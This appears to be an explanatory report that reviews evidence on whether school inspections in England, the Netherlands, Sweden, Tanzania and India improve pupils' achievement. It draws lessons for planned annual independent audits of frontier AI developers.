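# What School Inspection Research Suggests About Periodic External Audits of AI Developers

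## What are school inspections and AI developer audits, and why compare them?

In a school inspection, outside evaluators visit a school, judge it against set standards and report on it. England, Ireland and the Netherlands have inspected schools since the nineteenth century, when governments introduced mass schooling and wanted schools to follow central rules. Many other countries started only in recent decades. *Exploring the Changing Face of School Inspections* (Brown, McNamara and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 621 documents on the subject and found that the purpose of inspection had changed. Inspectors used to check compliance and, to some extent, judge individual teachers. Governments now also expect them to improve whole schools.

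AI developers will soon face something similar. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature can require a yearly audit, but the audit may not improve what a developer does during the rest of the year.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave", and Brown and colleagues place that idea at the root of all inspection systems. The idea concerns people who are being watched, but inspectors normally spend only two days in an English school roughly every four years. A school opens for about 190 days a year, so they see about one school day in 380. To be worth paying for, inspections have to improve what happens on the days when inspectors are absent.

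### One English inspection from start to finish

England's Ofsted, which dates from 1992, is the most studied school inspectorate. It chooses which schools to inspect mainly by how long ago it last inspected them. According to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), a school can expect a full inspection about once every four years, and by law the next one must come within five years of the end of the school year in which the last one took place. Ofsted inspects some schools with weaker or declining results after about two and a half years, and it can inspect any school at any time if it has concerns.

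Schools get little notice of an inspection. The lead inspector usually telephones on a Monday between 9.30 and 10am, and the team can be on site the next morning. In the rarer no-notice inspections, the school gets a call about 15 minutes before the inspectors arrive.

On Monday the lead inspector also reviews the previous report, a summary of the school's data, parents' survey answers, recent press coverage and any complaints, according to Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026). Inspectors can use a complaint to decide where to look, but they can't count it towards a grade. In a planning call of up to 90 minutes, the school's leaders then explain where they think they stand on the grading scale. Inspectors spend much of the visit testing that self-assessment. By 8am on the first day, the school must have its documents ready, including governors' minutes, attendance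 figures, records of exclusions and a list of child-protection referrals.

On site, inspectors first check the register of background checks on staff. They then go from classroom to classroom on what Ofsted calls learning walks, often with a school leader, looking at pupils' work and talking to pupils about it. They also choose about six or more pupils, mostly ones who are poor, disabled or known to social services, and examine in detail what school is like for them. They spend much of the first afternoon interviewing staff, including the person responsible for child protection, the special needs coordinator and a small, randomly chosen group. Around lunchtime and at the end of the day, they tell the school's leaders what they have found so far, and the leaders can point them to more evidence.

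Inspectors grade the school at the end of the second day. According to *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), Ofsted replaced its old system in November 2025 with a report card that grades six core areas on a five-point scale: "urgent improvement", "needs attention", "expected standard", "strong standard" and "exceptional". Inspectors start from the list of expected standards for each area and do not average across them. A school that misses one standard cannot get the "expected standard" grade for that area, however well it does on the rest, though minor inconsistencies do not count as a miss. Child protection is graded separately as "met" or "not met".

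A bad enough result puts the school in one of two legal categories of concern. "Requires significant improvement" generally follows from a single "urgent improvement" grade or a failure on child protection. The more serious category, "special measures", applies where inspectors also find that the school's leaders lack the capacity to make the needed improvements. Before either category becomes final, a separate group of experienced inspectors reviews the evidence.

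The school normally receives a draft report card within 18 working days and has five working days to comment. Ofsted then sends the final version, which the school must pass to every parent within another five working days. Ofsted also publishes it online.

A school's grades determine what follows an inspection. Ofsted's *School monitoring operating guide for inspectors* (2026) provides for one return visit within 24 months if any area "needs attention", up to five within 18 months if the school requires significant improvement, and up to six within 24 months if it is under special measures. Inspectors can raise a grade on these visits, but to lower one they ordinarily have to turn the visit into a full inspection. A council-maintained school that requires significant improvement or is under special measures also faces an order to become an academy, run by an independent trust.

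Some of this is likely to change soon. In November 2026 the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that the consequences of inspections need to change (Tes, *Powell*, 2026). Ofsted's chief inspector expects some reforms "really quickly" and others the following September (Chantler-Hicks, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*, 2026).

### How other countries do it

England's design is one of several. *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe* (Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2015) classifies national systems by how the inspectorate schedules visits, whether it judges teaching, results or both, and what consequences follow from its verdict.

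The Netherlands is the usual contrast with England on scheduling. The Dutch inspectorate became known for risk-based inspection, in which officials screen exam results, finances and complaints for warning signs and concentrate their visits on the schools that show them. Sweden differs from England more in what its inspectors judge. They check whether a school complies with the Education Act and list the shortcomings to correct, under threat of a fine, but they award no grade. Finland gave up routine inspection in the early 1990s and relies instead on schools and municipalities to evaluate themselves and on national tests of samples of pupils.

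How the report is used also varies. In England and the Netherlands, publication puts pressure on a school because parents can read the verdict and choose another school. In the German states, Brown and colleagues found that each school decides whether to publish. The report there mainly informs the school's own management.

Two systems outside Europe, New Zealand's and Dubai's, show how widely school inspection varies. *Auge y convergencia de los sistemas de inspección escolares* (Gardezi, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) compares them with those of Ireland and Pakistan. New Zealand has moved from inspection as an event towards a continuing partnership between each school and the state's evaluators. Dubai instead ordered yearly inspections of all schools from 2008. Since 2011 its inspection bureau has dealt only with private schools, which teach nearly 90% of the city's pupils and receive no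 state funding. These yearly inspections of private providers, with published reports, are about the closest school equivalent to what Illinois has ordered for AI companies. Dubai later cut its notice period from three weeks to five working days, reasoning that schools used to frequent inspection no longer needed time to prepare.

Comparing schools within one country is a more useful way to study inspection than ranking these systems by how well their pupils do. Finland has no school inspectors, but it also differs from England in how it trains teachers, how unequal its families are and much else, so we cannot infer the effect of having no inspectors from its test scores.

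### Four routes from a visit to a better school

Why should a two-day visit change anything? There are four main answers, and they rely on different people doing different things.

Inspection can change schools in four ways. First, it sets expectations. Ofsted publishes its standards, so a head teacher can read them and reorganise the school years before an inspector arrives. Second, it gives feedback. Inspectors tell school leaders what they found, and the leaders act on findings they may not have known about or wanted to know about. Third, it creates pressure through sanctions, such as the return visits and forced change of control that follow a failing grade in England. Fourth, it informs the public. Parents read the report and complain or choose another school, and the school responds in order to keep its pupils. To help parents, Ofsted has started to put performance data alongside the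 report cards, as announced in *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates to education* (2026).

Each route can fail. Expectations don't change what schools do if schools think the standards are wrong or the visit is too far off to matter. Feedback helps only if the inspector is right and the school has the means to act on it. Sanctions mostly affect schools close to the threshold for being sanctioned, and publicity works only if parents read the reports and can choose another school.

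The routes also differ in when and where their effects should appear, which affects what studies can detect. Feedback, sanctions and publicity all start with a visit, so a study can look for their effects by comparing recently inspected schools with similar schools still waiting. Expectations affect the waiting schools too. If they are the main route, both groups improve together and the comparison shows little or no difference, even though inspection is working. A small measured effect of a visit is therefore compatible with a larger effect of the whole system, though it does not show that there is one.

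Ehren and colleagues tried to find out how inspection changes schools by surveying 2,239 head teachers in the Netherlands, England, Sweden, Ireland, the Czech Republic and the Austrian province of Styria. According to the heads, the most effective inspectorates combine regular visits with extra ones chosen by risk, judge both teaching and results, and publish a report on each school. Inspection seemed to work by improving schools' self-evaluation and by making parents and others aware of what the report said. The heads also reported that inspection led schools to narrow the curriculum and discourage teachers from trying new methods. These findings rest on heads' accounts of their own schools, and heads who feel watched have reason to report a lot of improvement. The survey is therefore better evidence of how inspection might work than of whether pupils learn more.

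### Reading an effect size

To find out whether pupils learn more, researchers compare test scores. Tests use different scales, so the usual practice is to divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average score with inspection − average score without it) / SD

For comparison, the standard deviation (SD) of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD would make men about 7 millimetres taller. That difference would show up clearly in the height records of an army, though nobody would notice it in a friend.

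If pupils in inspected schools average 101.5 on a test with an SD of 15, and pupils in comparable schools average 100, the effect is 1.5/15, or 0.1 SD. That would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 54% of pupils. This is a small gain for one child, but it may be worth having from a policy that reaches every school in a country, depending on what the policy costs.

An effect size depends on whether the gain is divided by the SD of individual pupils' scores or of school averages, which vary less. If the school averages in this example had an SD of 5 points, the same gain of 1.5 points would come out as 0.3 SD, three times the figure based on individual pupils. Small effects also take large samples to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, a simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 pupils in each group. In practice it needs more, because pupils in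 the same school resemble one another.

### Audit, evaluation and self-assessment

The vocabulary is less settled for AI. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, which may make the words lose their meaning. Three activities need to be distinguished.

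A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The developer, an outside firm or a public AI safety body (a government institute, office or agency that tests models or supervises their developers) can run one. A self-assessment is the developer's own account of its risks and safeguards, which companies often publish as a risk report. In an audit, also called a third-party audit, an independent outsider examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether it follows its rules. Those rules usually include a frontier AI framework, the company's published procedure for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

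Suppose a framework requires the company to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above some threshold. The test is the evaluation. If the company reports that the model scored below the threshold and that the risk is therefore low, that report is the self-assessment. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test as described, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether anyone changed the threshold afterwards. The evaluation resembles a school exam, the self-assessment resembles a school's self-evaluation, and the audit resembles a school inspection.

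The value of an audit depends partly on its independence. Bogen asks whether the developer controls which systems the assessor may examine, what the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings anyone else may see. An assessor who is given access on the company's terms may learn a great deal but be free to disclose little of it. Scope also matters, and Bogen argues that an open-ended search for possible harms finds problems nobody had listed, while a check against one defined requirement is good at forcing action. An audit against a company's own framework is closer to the narrow check. It can usefully establish that the company kept its rules, even though those rules may be poor.

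### What schools can offer

School inspections are useful to study mostly because there are so many of them. Ofsted carried out 5,904 inspections in the 2024/25 school year, according to its *Main findings* (2025), and England has nearly 22,000 state-funded schools. By August 2025 Ofsted had inspected 98% of them under the standards it introduced in 2019. Because schools are inspected in different years, researchers can nearly always compare inspected schools with schools still waiting for a visit. The government also exempted schools with the top grade from routine inspection between May 2012 and November 2020, which lets researchers study what happens when visits stop.

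Schools also have a measure of success that inspectors do not produce. Other bodies set and mark the national tests and examinations, and pupils take them whether or not their school has been inspected. Ofsted's *The 'achievement' grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* compares the first report-card grades with schools' results, though it covers less than six months of inspections and Ofsted draws no firm conclusions from it. The grades are not fully independent of the results, because inspectors read a school's past results before they visit. This is a much bigger problem for studying whether grades agree with results than for studying whether results rise after a visit.

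AI audits have nothing like the record of school inspections yet. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and no safety test is as widely accepted as a national exam, so each point of the comparison with schools needs to be checked before anyone relies on it. This report reviews the school evidence first, starting with whether pupils in inspected schools learn more.

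## Do inspections raise pupils' achievement on average?

Inspections seem to change pupils' test scores very little on average. Researchers have found slight falls in England and a slight rise in the Netherlands. Where schools were selected for inspection at random, the average effect was close to zero. These results all concern the effect of a visit, and the effect of having an inspectorate at all is harder to measure and may be larger.

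### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose a school would average 50 over many years if nothing about it changed. One year, by chance, its pupils are weaker than usual and it scores 42. The low score prompts an inspection. The next year, the school's luck is as likely to be good as bad, so we should expect it to score about 50 even if the inspection has no effect. Anyone who compares the two years will then see a gain of about eight points and may credit the inspection. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

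In practice nobody knows a school's true average, and a low score usually reflects both bad luck and real weakness. Suppose that schools' true averages have an SD of 6 points around a national average of 50, and that luck adds yearly variation with an SD of 4 points. True differences make up 36/(36 + 16), or about 69%, of the variance in one year's scores. A school that scores 42 will typically have a true average of about 50 − 0.69 × 8, or 44.5, so we should expect a rebound of 2.5 points. If pupils' scores have an SD of 15, that rebound is about 0.16 SD, several times the gain that Dutch researchers have attributed to inspection.

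Something like this seems to happen in English schools. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, looked at schools that Ofsted had judged more harshly than their exam results suggested. Many then improved a great deal. The same pattern appeared in exams that pupils sat within months of the visit, when the inspection could hardly have affected the results.

The problem also limits what we can learn from following a single school. *Does school inspection lead to school improvement?* (Doherty, McNamara and colleagues, 2025) traced an initially low-performing Irish secondary school through three inspections over 15 years. Such a study can describe how a school used its inspection reports, but it can't separate the reports' effect from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

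Comparing inspected schools with uninspected ones helps only if the uninspected schools had equally bad luck beforehand. The comparison also misses the effect of expecting a visit, which both groups share. If the prospect of a visit raised every school's score by 3 points and the visit itself added half a point, the comparison would show a gain of only half a point. It would also miss any harm that the constant threat of inspection does to all schools.

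### What happens to results after a visit

The early English studies were discouraging. Rosenthal (2000), in *The cost of regulation in education*, found that an Ofsted inspection had a small but statistically significant negative effect on a secondary school's exam results. The published version of 2004 covered about 2,300 schools, according to Norgren (2024), in *Towards Evidence-Based School Accountability in Sweden*. Results dipped in the year of the visit, with no effect the year after. Staff may have spent teaching time preparing for inspectors. Rosenthal argued that any assessment of Ofsted should count the dip among its negative effects.

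In *Do OFSTED inspections of secondary schools make a difference to GCSE results?*, Shaw, Newton and colleagues (2003) modelled GCSE results at more than 3,000 schools that Ofsted inspected between 1992 and 1997. GCSEs are the exams English pupils take at about 16. Inspection did not improve results at ordinary comprehensives, the non-selective schools that most pupils attend. It was associated with slight gains at types of school whose results were already far above or below average, such as selective schools.

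Tes' *Ofsted 'makes results worse'* reports that in mixed comprehensives, the share of pupils getting five good GCSEs was about half a percentage point lower than expected in the year of the inspection, and that the effect persisted. That is one pupil in a year group of 200. In some other types of school, the share rose by up to 2 percentage points. Because this measure counts only whether a pupil got five good grades, it misses any change among pupils well above or below that threshold. The researchers also adjusted only for differences between schools that they could observe.

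Luginbuhl, Webbink and de Wolf (2007), in *Do School Inspections Improve Primary School Performance?*, tried to account for the unobserved differences. They used the Cito test, a multiple-choice test that most Dutch pupils took at about 12 and that helped decide their type of secondary school. Their data covered about 720,000 pupils in 6,230 schools from 1999 to 2003. Inspectors made two kinds of visit, one lasting about a day and the other two to three days.

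The researchers used what economists call a fixed-effects model, which gives each school its own baseline. In simplified form, it is:

pupil's score = school's usual level + effect of a past inspection + effects of the year and of background + chance

The model removes lasting differences between schools, so a school in a poor area that always scores low doesn't make inspection look harmful. But the model doesn't remove temporary changes. If inspectors visit a school because it had an unusually bad year, its recovery can still look like an effect of the visit.

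Scores were 0.019 SD higher in the first year after an inspection and 0.023 SD higher in the second. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 51% of pupils. The estimates for the third and fourth years were 0.009 and 0.013 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Gains in arithmetic were larger, at around 0.03 SD in all four years. Luginbuhl and colleagues concluded that longer inspections worked better than shorter ones. That was true in the first year (0.028 against 0.017 SD) but not in the second (0.023 against 0.025 SD).

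Even so small a gain, if it is real, could be worth having, because inspections are cheap. Luginbuhl and colleagues compare them with an experiment in Tennessee in which cutting classes by seven pupils for four years raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 SD. Cuts of that size require about a third more teachers, whereas an inspection takes a few days.

A newer Swedish study by Norgren follows schools for longer. It uses data from 2013 to 2022 on 800 public lower-secondary schools, 85 of which were inspected in 2017 or early 2018. The pandemic then stopped new inspections, so Norgren could follow these 85 schools for up to five years with few repeat visits. The method compares changes, so if inspected schools improve by 3 points while similar schools improve by 2, the estimated effect is 1 point.

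Similar schools were hard to find because the Swedish inspectorate had picked the schools it thought most at risk. It had published its criteria, so Norgren could approximate them with data on complaints, pupils' sense of safety, teachers' opinions of the principal and pupils' backgrounds. Norgren then gave more weight to uninspected schools that looked more like the inspected ones. The weighting made the two groups much more alike on most measures, but it overcorrected on safety, so the inspected group looked safer than the comparison group.

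Norgren found a negligible effect overall, with a few large estimates that are hard to interpret:

- Teachers' grades were 0.24 SD higher in inspected schools in 2021, but in no other year. Sweden had cancelled its national tests that year, so teachers had no outside benchmark and may have graded more generously.
- Mathematics test scores were 0.23 SD higher in 2022. The result was no longer statistically significant after Norgren dropped schools that entered or left the data during the period, or analysed the 2017 and 2018 inspections separately.
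- The separate analysis also showed a fall of 0.3 SD in mathematics in the year of the visit, among schools inspected in 2017. This resembles the dip that Rosenthal found in England.

These effects look much larger than the Dutch ones partly because Norgren measured them in standard deviations of school averages, not of pupils' scores. If school averages vary a third as much as pupils' scores, the Dutch gain of 0.02 to 0.03 SD would be 0.06 to 0.09 SD on Norgren's scale. With only 85 inspected schools, the Swedish study could easily have missed a gain of that size.

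### When chance decides who gets a visit

The best protection against regression to the mean is to choose schools at random, because a school is then no more likely to be inspected after an unusually bad year. From 1999 to 2001, the Dutch inspectorate drew about 750 schools at random for the longer type of inspection because it needed a representative sample for its annual report on the state of education.

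Luginbuhl and colleagues estimated the effect on these schools separately. Total scores were 0.005 SD higher after one year, 0.006 SD higher after two and no higher after three. The 95% confidence interval for the first year, about −0.011 to 0.021 SD, includes zero and barely includes the 0.019 SD found for all inspections, so the researchers describe the two results as consistent.

However, the random visits were all long, and the first-year estimate for long visits in general was 0.028 SD, which is outside the interval. Luginbuhl and colleagues suggest that inspectors normally pick schools with more room for improvement, which would then benefit more. Regression to the mean could produce the same gap. The gap may also be partly chance, because the intervals are probably too narrow. The model treats classmates' scores as independent after allowing for the school's usual level, even though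 classmates share a teacher.

Arithmetic again looked best in the random sample, with a statistically significant gain of 0.021 SD in the second year. But this was the only significant result among 15 estimates (five scores over three years). With a 5% threshold, we would expect about one estimate in 20 to be significant by chance even if inspection had no effect.

A more recent experiment comes from Tanzania, which introduced a new kind of inspection in more than 21,000 schools between 2017 and 2019. Inspectors spent several days at a school, rated it and recommended improvements. *Local Bureaucrats and School Governance Reform at Scale* (Cilliers and Habyarimana, 2023; final paper 2026) evaluated the reform in a nationally representative sample of 397 schools, 199 of which were randomly assigned to a control group. Inspection alone "did nothing for student learning", according to the Center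 for Global Development's *A $24,000 Text Message Tweak Made a National School Program Work*.

The inspections themselves were not obviously at fault. Inspectors were trained and made their visits, pupils at higher-rated schools went on to learn more, and head teachers said they had learned something new about their schools. The problem was the follow-up, because the local education officers who visited each school about every two weeks, and could have pressed it to act, worked for a different ministry and did not get the reports directly. Only a fifth of them could produce a copy.

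For a randomly chosen half of the inspected schools, the researchers therefore texted the local officer a summary of the recommendations roughly every two months. After two years, pupils in inspected schools with the messages scored 0.11 SD higher than those in inspected schools without them. The Center for Global Development reports that the whole gain came from regions where a donor had given officers motorbikes, fuel money and training. The messages raised learning by 0.21 SD in those regions and had no detectable effect elsewhere.

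Tanzania's schools are very different from Europe's, so the null result for inspection alone may not hold in Europe. But the experiment suggests that accurate feedback can fail to help pupils because it never reaches someone able to act on it. The gains were in Kiswahili and English, with none in mathematics, so the Dutch pattern of larger gains in arithmetic is not universal.

### Does the threat of a visit help?

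None of these studies measures the deterrent effect of expecting a visit.

Luginbuhl and colleagues note that they did not study the effect of having an inspectorate, and Norgren makes the same point about Sweden. Measuring that effect would require schools that expect no inspection, which are rare in a country with an inspectorate.

One way around this is to compare whole countries. A national threat of inspection reaches every school, so its effect should show up in a country's average. In *Testing*, Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann examined whether a country's scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, changed when it changed how it tested pupils and monitored teachers. Their data covered more than two million pupils in 59 countries between 2000 and 2015.

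More monitoring of teachers, a category that includes the use of inspectorates, had no significant effect in most countries and a negative effect in those with very high scores. By contrast, moving from no use to full use of standardised tests that let outsiders compare schools was associated with an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The monitoring result is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but it isn't strong, because the category covers more than inspection and countries that change how they monitor teachers may also be changing other things.

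Another way is to see what happens when the threat of inspection is removed, as it largely was for England's top-rated schools during their exemption from 2012 to 2020, although Ofsted could still visit them if it had concerns. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers the first full year after the exemption ended. Of about 370 schools that had a full graded inspection, 17% kept the top grade, 62% fell to "good" and 21% fell further. Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, said this showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better" (Whittaker, *Four in five 'outstanding' schools lose top Ofsted grade*).

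The schools may well have got worse, but the figures can't show that the lack of inspection was the cause. Some schools will have earned the top grade partly through luck, so we should expect them to do worse the next time. Ofsted had also changed its standards, and 82% of the exempt schools had never been inspected under either of the two most recent sets. It first reinspected the schools that had waited longest, on average more than 13 years. Whittaker reports in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that 40% of such schools kept the top grade in a later year. We also can't tell from a lower inspection grade whether pupils learned less.

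Northern Ireland might offer a better test. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Assessing the Quality of Education in Northern Ireland* reports that school inspections there were restricted for almost a decade. The restrictions were not confined to top-rated schools, so a study would avoid one of the problems with the English exemption, though it would still need comparable schools elsewhere.

### How much a null average can tell us

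The broadest summary of this research is a review by Hofer, Holzberger and Reiss (2020). They screened 5,287 studies published between 1990 and April 2018 and kept 30, according to Hofer (2019), in *Forschungssynthesen an der TU München*. Norgren reports that 58% of the effects estimated in these studies were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 58% figure covers 25 kinds of outcome, including teaching methods and effects on staff, so it doesn't mean that 58% of the estimates for achievement were null. It also doesn't show that inspection usually has no effect. If every study had a 42% chance of detecting a real effect, about 58% would miss it. However, the significant results include harmful effects as well as helpful ones, and some come from studies that only measured correlations. The Technical University of Munich's *New review published in the journal Studies in Educational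 Evaluation* reports "no strong indication" of a positive effect on achievement.

Small effects are hard to rule out because detecting a gain of 0.02 SD takes nearly 40,000 pupils in each group, about 25 times as many as detecting a gain of 0.1 SD. The research so far makes a large average gain from routine visits unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a gain as small as the Dutch one.

An average near zero can also occur when inspections have a larger effect on a few schools. If 5% of inspected schools gained 0.1 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.005 SD, the same as the first-year estimate for the random Dutch sample. *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015) found that test scores rose in English schools after inspectors gave them a failing grade.

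Parents' reactions can lower the average too. Researchers at ISER, a social research institute at the University of Essex, found that parents in England helped their children less after good news from an inspection. Pupils whose families got good news early in the school year did significantly worse in their GCSEs than those whose families got it later. A school could therefore teach better after an inspection without getting better results.

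Defenders of inspection also reply that it has aims that test scores don't measure, such as making sure that schools check the backgrounds of their staff. The review by Hofer and colleagues partly supports this defence. It found that inspection can enforce government policy, and that schools adjusted their teaching and curriculum to the official standards and did better on tests of the skills in those standards. Whether that is good for pupils depends on the standards and on what schools stopped teaching to meet them.

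Inspection also produces information. Hussain found that Ofsted's ratings help distinguish more effective schools from less effective ones, even after accounting for the usual data on schools. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues in *Ofsted* (2023) that England has no other good way to inform parents and challenge schools. It also reports that 83% of school leaders who answered recent post-inspection surveys thought the benefits of their inspection outweighed the harms, though such surveys can't show whether pupils gain from inspections.

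This defence is weaker where a government has justified inspection as a way to raise achievement. The Swedish inspectorate's stated purpose includes "enhanced achievement", but according to Norgren, nobody had previously evaluated the effect of its visits on achievement.

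## Does it matter whether a bad report has consequences?

A bad report seems to do more good when it has consequences. In England, failing an inspection meant public embarrassment, repeat visits and sometimes new leadership, and it raised pupils' test scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. That is several times the average gain that Luginbuhl and colleagues found for inspections in the Netherlands. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, officials graded schools and had them write improvement plans but penalised nobody, and researchers found no change in teaching or learning. However, England and Madhya Pradesh differ in many other ways. Some failing English schools also got extra help, which makes it harder to tell whether the threat, the help or both produced the gains.

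### Telling the effect of failing from a rebound

In *The School Inspector Calls*, published in Education Next, the economist Iftikhar Hussain studied English primary schools that failed an inspection between 2005/06 and 2008/09. Ofsted then graded schools "outstanding", "good", "satisfactory" or failing, and it failed about 6% of them. Hussain found that a drop of 10 percentile points in a school's test results made it about 3 percentage points more likely to fail an inspection the following year. Some of those drops must have been bad luck, so we should expect failing schools' results to rebound the next year through regression to the mean.

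To remove this rebound, Hussain used the dates of the national tests. England's 11-year-olds took them in the second week of May, and schools received the results in mid-July. Inspections went on all year, so a school that failed one between September and November had up to eight months to respond before its pupils sat the tests. A school that failed between mid-May and mid-July had no time, because its pupils had already sat them.

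The schools that failed in summer show how large the rebound would have been without a failed inspection. As Hussain (2011) explains in *School inspections*, inspectors who visited in June did not yet know the May results, so they had to use the previous year's, just as inspectors had in September. If bad luck in those tests helped push schools into failing, it should have done so equally in both groups, and both should have rebounded equally in May. Any extra gain in the schools that failed in autumn should then come from failing the inspection.

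Suppose the schools that failed in autumn and the schools that will fail in June both averaged 42 points in last year's tests. This May, the June group averages 44.5. Those schools have not failed yet, so their 2.5-point rise must be the rebound. If the autumn group averages 46.3, it has gained a further 1.8 points, which is the effect of failing. With an SD of 15 points, that effect is 0.12 SD. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the autumn group's whole 4.3-point gain to failing.

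Hussain also checked that the two groups were alike before they failed, and found similar earlier test results, shares of poor pupils and previous inspection grades. A smaller bias may remain, because a school that was already improving on its own might fail in October but pass in June, when inspectors would see better teaching. The summer group would then contain fewer improving schools than the autumn group, and the comparison would somewhat overstate the effect of failing.

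Hussain found that failing raised scores by 0.12 SD in mathematics and by 0.07 to 0.09 SD in English, which he equates to between a third and half a year of ordinary teaching. Pupils who had done badly in their tests at age seven gained the most:

| Pupils' scores at age seven | Gain in mathematics (SD) | Gain in English (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
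| Top quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Hussain's explanation is that low-scoring pupils tend to have poorer parents, who may find it harder to judge a school or complain about it. Teachers may have been making less effort for these pupils, leaving more room for improvement once inspectors were watching.

### Did pupils really learn more?

A failing school has a strong incentive to raise its scores, even by means other than better teaching. Hussain looked for signs of three kinds of gaming.

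One way for a school to raise its scores is to keep weak pupils away from the tests. If schools that failed inspection in autumn had done this, the pupils who sat the tests there would, for example, have had better scores at age seven or been less likely to have special needs. Adjusting for these and other characteristics barely changed the estimates.

Schools also do not seem to have neglected pupils who were far from Level 4, the standard by which the government judged primary schools. Pupils gained at every level of earlier attainment, and the weakest gained most. Schools may still have focused somewhat on pupils close to Level 4, since most pupils reached it in those years and the borderline ones were often fairly weak. Hussain called the evidence on targeting "mixed" but found no group of pupils that lost out.

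Finally, teachers could have drilled pupils for the test. The benefits of drilling should fade quickly, so Hussain looked at the same pupils' test scores at age 14, three years after they left primary school. Their mathematics and English scores were still 0.05 SD higher, about half the original gain. Test score gains tend to fade anyway, even when schools have little incentive to inflate them. This check is the most convincing of the three, because by then the pupils had different teachers and were sitting a different test.

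*Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* reports no effect on test scores at schools that inspectors rated highly, and Hussain infers that evaluation and feedback do very little for schools that pass, at least in the short term. This suggests that the gains at failing schools came from the consequences of failing. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because a highly rated school escapes the penalties and also receives less criticism and has less to fix.

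### Schools just above and below the failing line

Secondary schools show a similar gain. *How should we treat under-performing schools* (Allen and Burgess, 2012) compared schools that narrowly failed an inspection with schools that narrowly passed, using inspections from 2002/03 to 2008/09 and GCSE exam results.

Inspectors marked each school on between 19 and 65 criteria, depending on the year. Allen and Burgess used the shares of failing and merely satisfactory marks to work out how close each school was to failing overall. No fixed rule turned the marks into a verdict, so schools with similar marks could pass or fail. Ofsted also sent whichever inspector was free. The verdict on a borderline school was therefore partly a matter of luck, which makes it fair to compare schools that just failed with schools that just passed, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design.

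Allen and Burgess prefer to compare about 200 of the best failing schools with about 200 of the worst passing ones. Two years after the inspection, failing had raised GCSE results by 0.10 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.15), or one grade higher in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. The gain was about half as large after one year, which makes sense because GCSE courses last two years. It persisted into the third and fourth years.

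Allen and Burgess checked their method by pretending first that the failing line lay in the middle of the "satisfactory" schools, and then that the schools had failed two years earlier than they did. They found no effect in either case, as they should if the method is sound.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The 0.10 SD figure compares each school's results with those from the year just before its inspection, when results at failing schools had typically been falling for two or three years. The gain was 0.03 to 0.06 SD when measured against a longer run of earlier years. Researchers using this design also usually adjust for each school's distance from the line. When Allen and Burgess added that adjustment to their main method, the estimate became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They argue that the adjustment was unnecessary because they compared each school with its own past and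 the adjustment explained nothing further.

Moving pupils into easier subjects explains at most part of the improvement, because results also rose in mathematics, which every pupil has to take. They rose by between a tenth and a fifth of a grade in mathematics, and by less in English. But weak pupils gained little, the opposite of what Hussain found in primary schools. League tables counted the pupils who got five good GCSEs, so secondary schools may have concentrated on pupils with a realistic chance of getting them. Allen and Burgess also suggest that weaker pupils may have benefited less from a school's new focus on exams.

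These borderline schools received very little from the government when they failed. Nearly all got the milder of the two failing verdicts, then called a "notice to improve". The school had to amend its improvement plan within 10 working days, and Ofsted came back after six to eight months and again after about a year. School leaders could attend a seminar, but the school got no extra money. Allen and Burgess describe the treatment as essentially an instruction to improve combined with public shame, since local newspapers usually reported the verdict.

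They could not show that shame caused the gains. If it had, they reasoned, a school should react more strongly when no other school nearby had failed. They found no such pattern, although areas with many failing schools are also poorer, which complicates the comparison. The schools' intake fell by only about five pupils out of 180, too few to rule out chance. Primary schools may lose more pupils, since *Not Just Test Scores* (Hussain, 2013) found that primary enrolment responded to the top and bottom grades but not to those in between.

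### Reports without consequences in Madhya Pradesh

Every failing school in England faces consequences, so there is no group of failing schools without consequences to compare them with. The closest comparison comes from Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, which drew on Ofsted's example when it designed a school quality programme but left out the sanctions. The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh tested the programme, and J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, describes their study in *The Impact of a Public Sector Management Program on Student Learning Outcomes*.

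The schools badly needed to improve. In 2016 only 31% of fifth-graders in the state's government schools could read a text meant for second-graders, and 15% could do division. In 2010 about a quarter of teachers were absent on a typical day.

Under the programme, a local official called a resource coordinator rated each school's teaching, leadership and relations with the community, with help from an outside evaluator such as a retired head teacher. The school then wrote a plan to address its weaknesses. The coordinator was supposed to return every three months to check progress.

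Muralidharan and Singh worked in five districts with 11,235 schools, which the state had grouped into 308 clusters. They randomly assigned 51 clusters, with 1,774 schools, to the programme and 102 clusters, with 3,661 schools, to carry on as before.

The programme appeared to go well. Coordinators completed assessments in 93% of the schools. The assessments were informative and harsh, with 91% of schools rated below standard. Schools wrote their plans and uploaded them to the programme's website.

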